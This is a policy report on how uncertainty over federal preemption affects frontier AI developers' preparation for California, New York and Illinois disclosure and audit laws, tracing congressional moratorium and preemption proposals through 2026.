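# Federal preemption uncertainty and frontier labs' preparation for state AI testing mandates

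## Background: frontier developers, state duties and federal preemption

Federal preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It shapes the rules for most large American industries, including medicines, banking, air travel and car safety, and since 2025 it has threatened a new group of state laws on artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and contain severe risks, and Illinois also requires outside audits. Members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to displace such laws or discourage states from passing them, but by December 2026 no federal statute had done so. Companies covered by these laws therefore have to decide how much to spend preparing for duties that Congress or a court may later remove.

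### Frontier developers and the first state laws

Most of these laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal texts by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the definitions match closely. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also exceed a revenue threshold. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, set that threshold at $500 million a year. The bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

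The statutes contain no official list of these companies, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* comes close to one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Some of the twelve may fall outside the laws, since a company can publish a policy without having trained a model above the threshold.

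Congress has debated many AI bills but passed no general AI statute, so states moved first. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants one national rulebook, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few concern frontier developers. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

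In SB 53, California's legislators found that the major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, reproduces this finding and pairs it with the French company Mistral AI's documentation for its Mixtral models, which gave benchmark scores but very little on safety testing. The dataset labels this a violation of SB 53. Mistral released the first Mixtral model in late 2023, almost two years before the law existed, so the documentation could not have violated the law at the time, but it does illustrate the thin reporting that the legislators complained of. Because SB 53 required something the leading companies already did, those companies had existing frameworks to build on.

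Whether states should regulate AI at all is still disputed. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told a Washington panel on December 1, 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not, and that they can try different approaches for federal lawmakers to build on. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued on the same panel that companies with customers in all 50 states need one consistent standard, and that state laws with differing definitions of an AI product would leave developers unsure which rules apply to them. Keith (2026) reported the exchange in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

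### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when state law conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that courts applying the clause look above all for what Congress intended, and that they recognise three forms of preemption.

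Express preemption occurs when Congress or an agency states explicitly that federal law displaces state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court relied on that provision to stop a state from regulating how airlines advertise fares.

Courts can also infer preemption where no clause provides for it. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and the federal law, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. In 2011, makers of generic drugs defeated state-law claims over missing warnings because federal law forbade them to change their labels on their own. In 2000, Honda defeated a state-law claim that it should have installed a driver's airbag. That claim obstructed the federal purpose because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose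 among restraints.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add their own rules, even ones consistent with federal law. In 1941 the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not run its own registration scheme for foreign nationals, because Congress had already enacted a complete one.

Each form of preemption requires a valid federal law, and Congress had not passed one for frontier AI by December 2026. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs federal agencies but does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state AI law, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares Chinese and American rules, likewise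 holds that preempting SB 53 or the RAISE Act would generally take an act of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission, however, has proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

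If Congress does legislate, much will depend on the statute's wording. A moratorium would bar states from passing or enforcing laws on a subject for a set period, with or without federal rules in their place. Under ceiling preemption, states may not impose requirements that exceed or differ from federal law on the same matter. The Federal Meat Inspection Act has such a clause, which bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has held that such wording displaces a state rule even where a company could easily obey both. Floor preemption displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. A ceiling that covered audits would therefore displace a state audit duty stricter than the federal rule, while a floor would leave it in force. Congress can also add a savings clause, which lists kinds of state law that the federal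 statute does not displace.

Even an enacted statute would not immediately end the uncertainty, because judges disagree about how to read preemption clauses. The Supreme Court has applied, though inconsistently, a presumption against preemption, under which federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. Since a 2016 decision, lower courts have split over whether the presumption still applies when a statute has an express preemption clause. Federal law can also preempt a claim by implication when the express clause does not cover it, as happened under the car safety statute in the Honda case.

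Preemption can also be partial. In a case about a collision at a railway crossing, the Supreme Court held that federal rules on train speed preempted the claim that the train had been going too fast, but not the claim that the crossing had inadequate warning devices. Federal law could likewise preempt a state AI law's audit requirement but leave its whistleblower protections in force. For a company, whether each duty survives therefore matters more than whether the law as a whole does.

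### What a company has to have in place

Compliance capacity means the staff, records, procedures, contracts and outside access that a company needs in order to meet a duty on time. For a frontier developer it comes to roughly this:

- a written framework, which sets out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the company's response to them, and its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
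- records of the tests on each model, complete enough for an outsider to follow;
- a named officer who answers for the framework;
- an auditor under contract;
- secure access for that auditor to unpublished material;
- an incident-reporting line from the engineers to the right state office.

Some of this is routine administrative work that has to be done in advance. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A company that waits until an incident to find the right form and official will use up much of the 72 hours.

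An auditor is harder to arrange. Many developers have some experience with external evaluation, in which people outside the company test a model's capabilities or safeguards. An independent auditor instead checks whether the company did what its own framework, or the law, requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's members work with outside assessors, but it expressly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance checks. Some proposals call for an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that would also judge whether the company's risk controls are adequate. A developer with a good network of outside testers may still have nobody who can perform an audit or this broader verification.

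According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, a 2026 bipartisan discussion draft from the House, would require large frontier developers to give their verifiers timely access to unredacted material, but would let the developers set reasonable security protocols and limits to protect trade secrets. Developers and verifiers will probably have to negotiate these terms, because an outsider who reads unredacted safety files could leak them.

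The closest available figure for set-up time is a deadline that legislators chose. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the same draft would give large frontier developers one year from enactment to retain a licensed verifier, and would require them to do so again every six months. The year may overstate how long a company itself needs, since the government would have to license the verifiers in the same period. But starting late would still do lasting damage, because the verifier would have to state which period and which materials its report covers. Although a company can pay more to find an auditor quickly, it cannot go back and create the records it should have kept when it ran its tests.

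### Prepare, prepare in part, or wait

In the simplest case, a state has enacted a duty, and a company knows when the duty begins but not whether it will still exist by then. The company can build its compliance capacity now, build some of it, or wait.

Suppose a state audit requirement takes effect in eighteen months and arranging an audit takes twelve. A developer can wait six months and still comply on time. After that, each further month of waiting makes the audit a month late if the law survives, but any money spent on preparing is wasted if it doesn't. Congress and the courts have no obligation to decide whether the law stands within those six months.

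Within weeks of the executive order, Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) concluded that the order's initiatives probably lacked a legal basis for broad preemption, and advised businesses to plan to keep complying with state laws. This advice is hard to fault for a law already in force, but it leaves open how much a company should build in advance for a duty that is still a year or two away.

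A company can assign each state duty a survival probability, meaning the chance that the duty is still enforceable when it falls due. This probability depends on whether the state keeps the law as well as on federal preemption. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on suits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reports. National politics also affects the probability. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the leading House bill so that it would displace only less stringent state laws. On the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia was not confident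 that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one either. These political developments raise the odds that the strictest state duties will survive, at least in the near term.

Companies are often unsure what a law means, as well as whether it will survive, and the two doubts call for different responses. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Schruers made a similar point about audits, for which lawmakers would first have to define what an auditor measures and against which standard. A company in this position knows it must act but may do the wrong thing. It can reduce that risk by asking the regulator, following an established standard, or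 doing somewhat more than the narrowest reading requires, but these steps don't make the law more likely to survive.

Doubt about enforcement is separate from doubt about whether a law is valid or clear. A state's attorney general may lack the staff or the will to bring a case under a valid, clear law. That lowers the expected penalty, but the duty still binds, and a later attorney general may take more interest. Federal pressure can add to this doubt without preempting the state law. The executive order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, and a state that wants the money could keep its statute unchanged but enforce it lightly. A company might take light enforcement as a sign that the law will not last, even though the law remains in force.

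### Timeline

Broadband Breakfast dates most of the main events so far, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* the two state signings.

- July 1, 2025: the Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
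- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado's governor signs a narrower replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act.
- July 1, 2026: the Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on its preemption statement.
- July 23, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting.
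- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes an outline that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor.

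## What the state laws require: disclosure, testing and independent audit

People often call the California, New York and Illinois laws testing mandates. That phrase can refer to any of four duties:

- running tests on a model;
- publishing how the company tests and what it found;
- stating whether outsiders took part in the tests;
- having an outside auditor check that the company complied.

A company that doubts whether a law will survive has to distinguish between these requirements, because some need far more preparation than others. A developer can describe its use of outside testers in a paragraph written shortly before a release, but it has to arrange an audit well in advance. All three states require both kinds of disclosure, in nearly identical words. None specifies a particular test, and only Illinois requires an audit.

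### Frameworks and transparency reports

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), came first and supplied most of the wording for the other two. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it secures model weights, and how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

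The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

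A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must also publish a transparency report. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Developers can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that labs usually publish with a model. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

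These provisions indirectly require large developers to test their models, but let them choose most of the tests. California's legislature listed no tests, set no pass mark and did not forbid the release of a model that performs badly. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so if the framework commits it to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons, the law makes that commitment binding. The developer must also summarise the results of its risk assessments, which in practice requires it to carry some out.

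New York amended its original law to adopt nearly the same rules as California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said that the legislature had agreed to changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article and moved the start date from 90 days after the act became law to January 1, 2027.

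New York's law still differs from California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a Californian one must describe how the company "approaches" it, so a vague framework might pass in California and fail in New York. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks, but the act gives it no express power to require an audit.

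Illinois legislators modelled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) substantially on the other two laws, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The Act adds the audit and a requirement that large developers publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

The Illinois duties also begin in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the whistleblower duties and the filing of company details with the state in January 2027, and the framework and the audit in January 2028. Transparency reports have no later start date, so they appear to be due from January 2027. During 2027, a large developer would therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. It can use the framework that California already requires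 it to publish.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | Frontier developers (models above 10^26 operations); most duties only for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | Same | Same |
| Running tests | Only as the developer's own framework commits it to | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Publishing methods and results | Framework, reviewed yearly; report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
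| Stating outsiders' role | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement, in each large developer's report | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
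| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Official text | California Legislature | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The statement is valid for two years in New York and one year in Illinois. In either state, the administering agency can itself impose a further penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that operates a frontier model without a current statement. The filing requirement is closer to company registration than to testing, but it is the easiest duty to breach by accident.

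The million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its basic transparency report breaks the law in all three states but faces no fine under these clauses. The fines are modest for large developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the threshold. The total could grow if a court counted each model or each missing document as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly limit what a continuing violation can cost.

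### No duty to use outside testers before release

None of the three laws clearly requires external evaluation before a model's release. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and state in its transparency report how far they were involved. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer can satisfy the disclosure duty by saying so in the report.

A state attorney general could still argue that a framework that rules out outside testers fails to describe how the company uses them, as the law requires. The framework has to cover "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and the law lists this alongside things the company plainly has to do, such as applying mitigations and responding to incidents.

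The duty to disclose the "extent" of outside testers' involvement probably doesn't require labs to use them, because the word makes most sense if the extent can vary, including down to none. When Illinois legislators wanted to require an outside auditor, they wrote that a developer "shall annually retain a third party", and they used no such words about testers. The Illinois audit doesn't make up for the lack of required outside testing either, because it is annual and a lab could release several models between audits.

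### What an Illinois auditor will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual audit as where Illinois goes significantly further than California and New York.

The auditor does not need a state licence, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the findings. These rules would stop a lab's investor from auditing the lab. It is less clear whether they would stop a firm that earns most of its income from testing one lab's models, because the act does not define a financial interest. The act also lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely.

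The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Illinois General Assembly did not name any, so Schruers's objection about undefined audit standards applies here. The first auditors and their clients will largely have to decide between themselves which standards to use.

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which sets rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. Section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare the developer's promises with its records. The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to its compliance procedures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority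 to carry out the framework.

Unlike an independent verification organization, the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. A company could set lax thresholds for dangerous capabilities, follow them and receive a clean report. Incident reporting is also outside the audit's formal scope because Section 15 covers it separately, although the auditor would review some of it when checking the framework's own incident procedures.

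The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. It may impose strict security, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbidding copying, note-taking or the removal of material. The act refers to materials and does not expressly entitle the auditor to use the model. An auditor who wanted to check a doubtful result by repeating the test would need the developer's consent, or would have to argue that access to the model was reasonably necessary.

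Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. State officials can request access to the report, but the same grounds for redaction apply. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the whole record. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

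A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that publishes no framework. An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself, though the Attorney General could sue over the failings it describes.

### The wait until 2028

The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, almost eighteen months after the signing. By December 2026, about thirteen of those months were left. If arranging an audit takes a year, a developer would need to start by about January 1, 2027 to avoid the risk of being late. The lead time may be quite different, since nobody has yet carried out an audit under the act.

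The wording of Illinois's act may allow further delay. From January 2028 a developer must retain an auditor "annually", but the act sets no deadline for the first report and does not state which period the first audit must cover. A company could claim that a contract signed late in 2028 satisfies the first year's duty, and the Attorney General could reply that the duty applies from the first day. The act's framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty, however, so a developer's records on that framework need to be in order from January 1, 2028, even if the auditor arrives months later.

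Companies that cross the revenue threshold later get much less time to prepare. A developer that first exceeds $500 million in revenue in 2028 would qualify as large in January 2029, and the audit duty would apply 90 days later, around April 1. A fast-growing lab that waits to see whether it will qualify could use up most of its preparation time.

Illinois also lets developers comply with its law by following federal rules that the state's emergency agency has designated. The agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions, including that they require independent audits and incident reports substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. A federal rule that copied California's 15-day limit for incident reports might not qualify, because Illinois's limit is shorter. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reporting.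 In Illinois, a federal audit law could replace the state audit without preempting it.

### California's rules for auditors

California, by contrast, chose to regulate the people who perform outside checks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026, CIO Dive reported.

The enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organizations. The agency must publish application requirements and criteria, and develop procedures for suspending a designation. It must consider whether an applicant has sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards.

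SB 813 does not require developers to deal with these organizations, and it expressly does not make hiring one or undergoing an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model in California. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers do have one modest incentive to get an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

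AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier draft that would have auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards when auditing AI under a state statute. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an unreviewed machine summary of another earlier draft, from March 2026, lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and a role for the agency in handling reports of misconduct. These duties all fall on auditors, and none of the accounts mentions a requirement that developers hire one.

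The two bills could still make audits easier to arrange, since a developer would be able to choose from vetted firms. But California's agency has until January 1, 2028 to set its criteria, and the Illinois audit duty begins that same day, so there may be no California-designated organizations yet when a developer needs its first Illinois audit. Illinois does not require the designation, so the developer could hire another auditor. Over time, one audit might serve both states, because SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements.

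### Stronger clauses that legislators dropped

Audit duties have been harder to enact than disclosure duties. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included an audit duty, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the bill a stricter version of SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025 without an audit duty. Because SB 1047 was stricter in general, the audit duty may not have been the reason for the veto.

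As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment removed that requirement before Hochul's final negotiations with the legislature.

SB 813 was also much stronger at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version that gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified the model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive texts, includes a milder version in which certification created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators later replaced this scheme with a state AI standards commission, then dropped the commission. Certification would always have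 been voluntary, so they removed an incentive for outside checks rather than a requirement.

Virginia's SB 384 followed a similar course. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that early versions would have set up a licensing system for verification organizations, but the enacted law only orders a study. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) confirms that the law imposes no requirements.

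Illinois is the exception, though its legislators delayed the audit requirement until a year after the act takes effect. There were few such bills, and each failed or shrank for different reasons. Still, they suggest that an audit duty has less political support than a disclosure duty, so companies could reasonably consider it less likely to survive. No state has enacted the stronger requirement that a model pass an outside test before release.

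### When a lab promises outside tests and skips them

A hard hypothetical case makes the differences between the four duties clearer. A large developer's published framework says that an outside organisation will test every new frontier model for biological and cyber risks before release. After a rival launches a new product, the developer rushes out its own model without those tests.

The developer has probably broken California law. SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside testers, but it does require them to comply with their own frameworks, and this developer didn't. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and the case would be fairly easy because the promise was specific. The claim would be much weaker if the framework had promised outside tests only "where appropriate".

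The transparency report makes the omission hard to hide. A truthful report would show that no outside evaluator took part, and anyone could compare it with the framework. Falsely claiming outside testing would probably be a second violation, because the law forbids materially false statements about compliance with a framework unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Leaving the subject out would make the report non-compliant.

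The developer might instead change its framework just before the release. The law permits this, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If it released the model during those 30 days, before publishing the new version, it could claim that it was following the new framework, and the Attorney General could respond that only the published framework counts. The California Legislature did not settle this question, and New York and Illinois copied the 30-day rule.

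New York's law would treat the case much the same way from January 2027, with larger fines for repeat violations. From 2028, detection will be more likely in Illinois. California's Attorney General depends on the company's own report, a whistleblower or a leak, and the company's report might be vague about what the outside testers did. An Illinois auditor would look for records of the promised tests and, if they were missing, would have to report that as a deviation if it was material. But the audit is annual and covers past conduct, so the public might have been using the model for months before the report appeared.

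A competitor that never promised outside tests could release a similar model with no external evaluation, state this in its transparency report and break none of the three laws. Companies therefore have some reason to promise less in their frameworks, especially while they are unsure how strictly states will enforce them. A developer that has already published a firm promise cannot withdraw it quietly, though, because it must publish both the change and its justification.

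## Attempts in Congress to displace state AI laws, from the 2025 moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly since May 2025 to displace state AI laws, so whether any developer undergoes the Illinois audit depends partly on Congress. The 2025 proposals would have suspended state laws without replacing them. The 2026 proposals would replace them with federal duties, and the latest would let states keep stricter rules.

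### What each kind of preemption would do to the Illinois audit

Suppose that Congress passes a statute on January 1, 2027, a year before Illinois's annual audit duty begins.

A ten-year moratorium would stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement until at least January 2037, and a three-year one until at least January 2030. Unless Congress added federal rules, developers would not have to undergo an audit in the meantime. Illinois would probably not have to pass its law again afterward, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not repeal it.

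Ceiling preemption would displace the Illinois audit requirement for as long as the federal statute remained in force. Whether developers need an audit would then depend only on federal law. If Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could not require one every year.

Under floor preemption, Illinois's audit requirement would stay in force if it protected the public better than the federal rule. A developer would have to satisfy both governments, probably with a single audit that met the stricter requirements. But if Congress required two audits a year, Illinois's annual audit would no longer be enough.

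### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put the first moratorium into H.R. 1, the 2025 tax and spending bill. Section 43201(c) would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. It exempted some laws, including ones that treated AI like other technology, but contained no federal safety duties. The House passed the bill by a single vote on May 22.

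The moratorium would also have covered the three frontier laws, though none existed yet, because it applied to any enforcement during the ten years, regardless of when a state passed the law. California could have enacted SB 53 that September but not enforced it until 2035.

The Senate needed a different design because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster and so needs only a simple majority, but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million, but they could decline the money and keep enforcing their laws. Opponents argued that the wording also put the rest of the $42 billion broadband program at risk.

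Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected to the clause from the start because she feared it would override her state's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted child safety laws and protections for a person's name and likeness, as long as those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have negated the exemptions, since a company could claim that almost any duty was a disproportionate burden.

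Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She argued that Congress should not block state protections for children and creators before it had passed its own, and she joined Democrats in an amendment to strip the clause. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had already turned against the moratorium. She said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it, and would oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause.

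The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the clause, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

### Why the vote did not settle the matter

The vote count exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the clause was going to lose, and its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. The proposal was also a specific one, a long freeze on state laws with no federal rules, placed inside a budget bill, so a senator could reject it and still want a national standard.

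The vote had no legal effect on later bills either. When the Senate deletes a clause, it neither confirms the states' powers nor prevents anyone from offering the same words again. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers had proposed new preemption language by November.

This time House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding preemption to the defence authorization bill, and President Trump publicly called for a single federal standard in that bill or a separate one. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members who dislike an addition may have to accept it or vote against the whole bill. But the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption had to win over Democrats. Scalise conceded in early December that he would have to look for another way to pass preemption, and Congress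 passed the defence bill without it. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws the same month.

A company watching these events could reasonably conclude that preemption was unlikely in any given month but might come with very little warning. The terms of the moratorium changed several times in six weeks, and the five-year compromise lasted about a day.

### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

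In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. The framework is a recommendation, so it does not displace any state law. The privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

Blackburn also drafted her own Senate bill, The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act (TRUMP AMERICA AI Act). Its general section on preemption is a savings clause, despite the title's reference to eliminating interstate chaos. Under that clause, the bill would not preempt generally applicable law, including common law and industry-specific rules, even where that law deals with AI.

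SB 53 may not count as generally applicable, since it covers only companies that train very large models. Even then, a law outside a savings clause still stands unless another provision preempts it or it conflicts with federal law. Blackburn's bill has separate sections on state laws about children's online safety and AI product liability, but audits of frontier developers do not obviously fit under either. Preemption seems more likely to come from a conflict with the bill's compulsory evaluation program for advanced AI.

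### The three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft paired federal duties with a freeze on state law. Under section 121, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The freeze would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

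The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including evaluating whether the model meets safety thresholds. States could still have regulated deployment and what came after. The state frontier laws cover both periods. In Illinois, for example, an auditor would check how a company tested a model before release, which the state could no longer have regulated, and how the company followed its framework afterward, which the state arguably still could have. Courts would have had to decide whether the audit requirement could survive in part.

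Trahan's office expected the freeze to reach well beyond frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office named California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and parts of SB 942, a law on watermarking AI content. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", in the draft's wording.

The federal duty to retain an independent verification organization would also have expired after three years, and it might have applied for only two because companies would have had up to a year to hire a verifier. If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, a large developer would have needed a federal verifier by the day the Illinois audit was due to begin. If Congress had then let both provisions lapse in January 2030, Illinois could have tried to enforce its audit again. Compliance staff would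 have prepared for a state audit, switched to a federal scheme and possibly switched back within about three years.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO among the groups that questioned the draft's preemption clause, while two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The co-chairs of a separate House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

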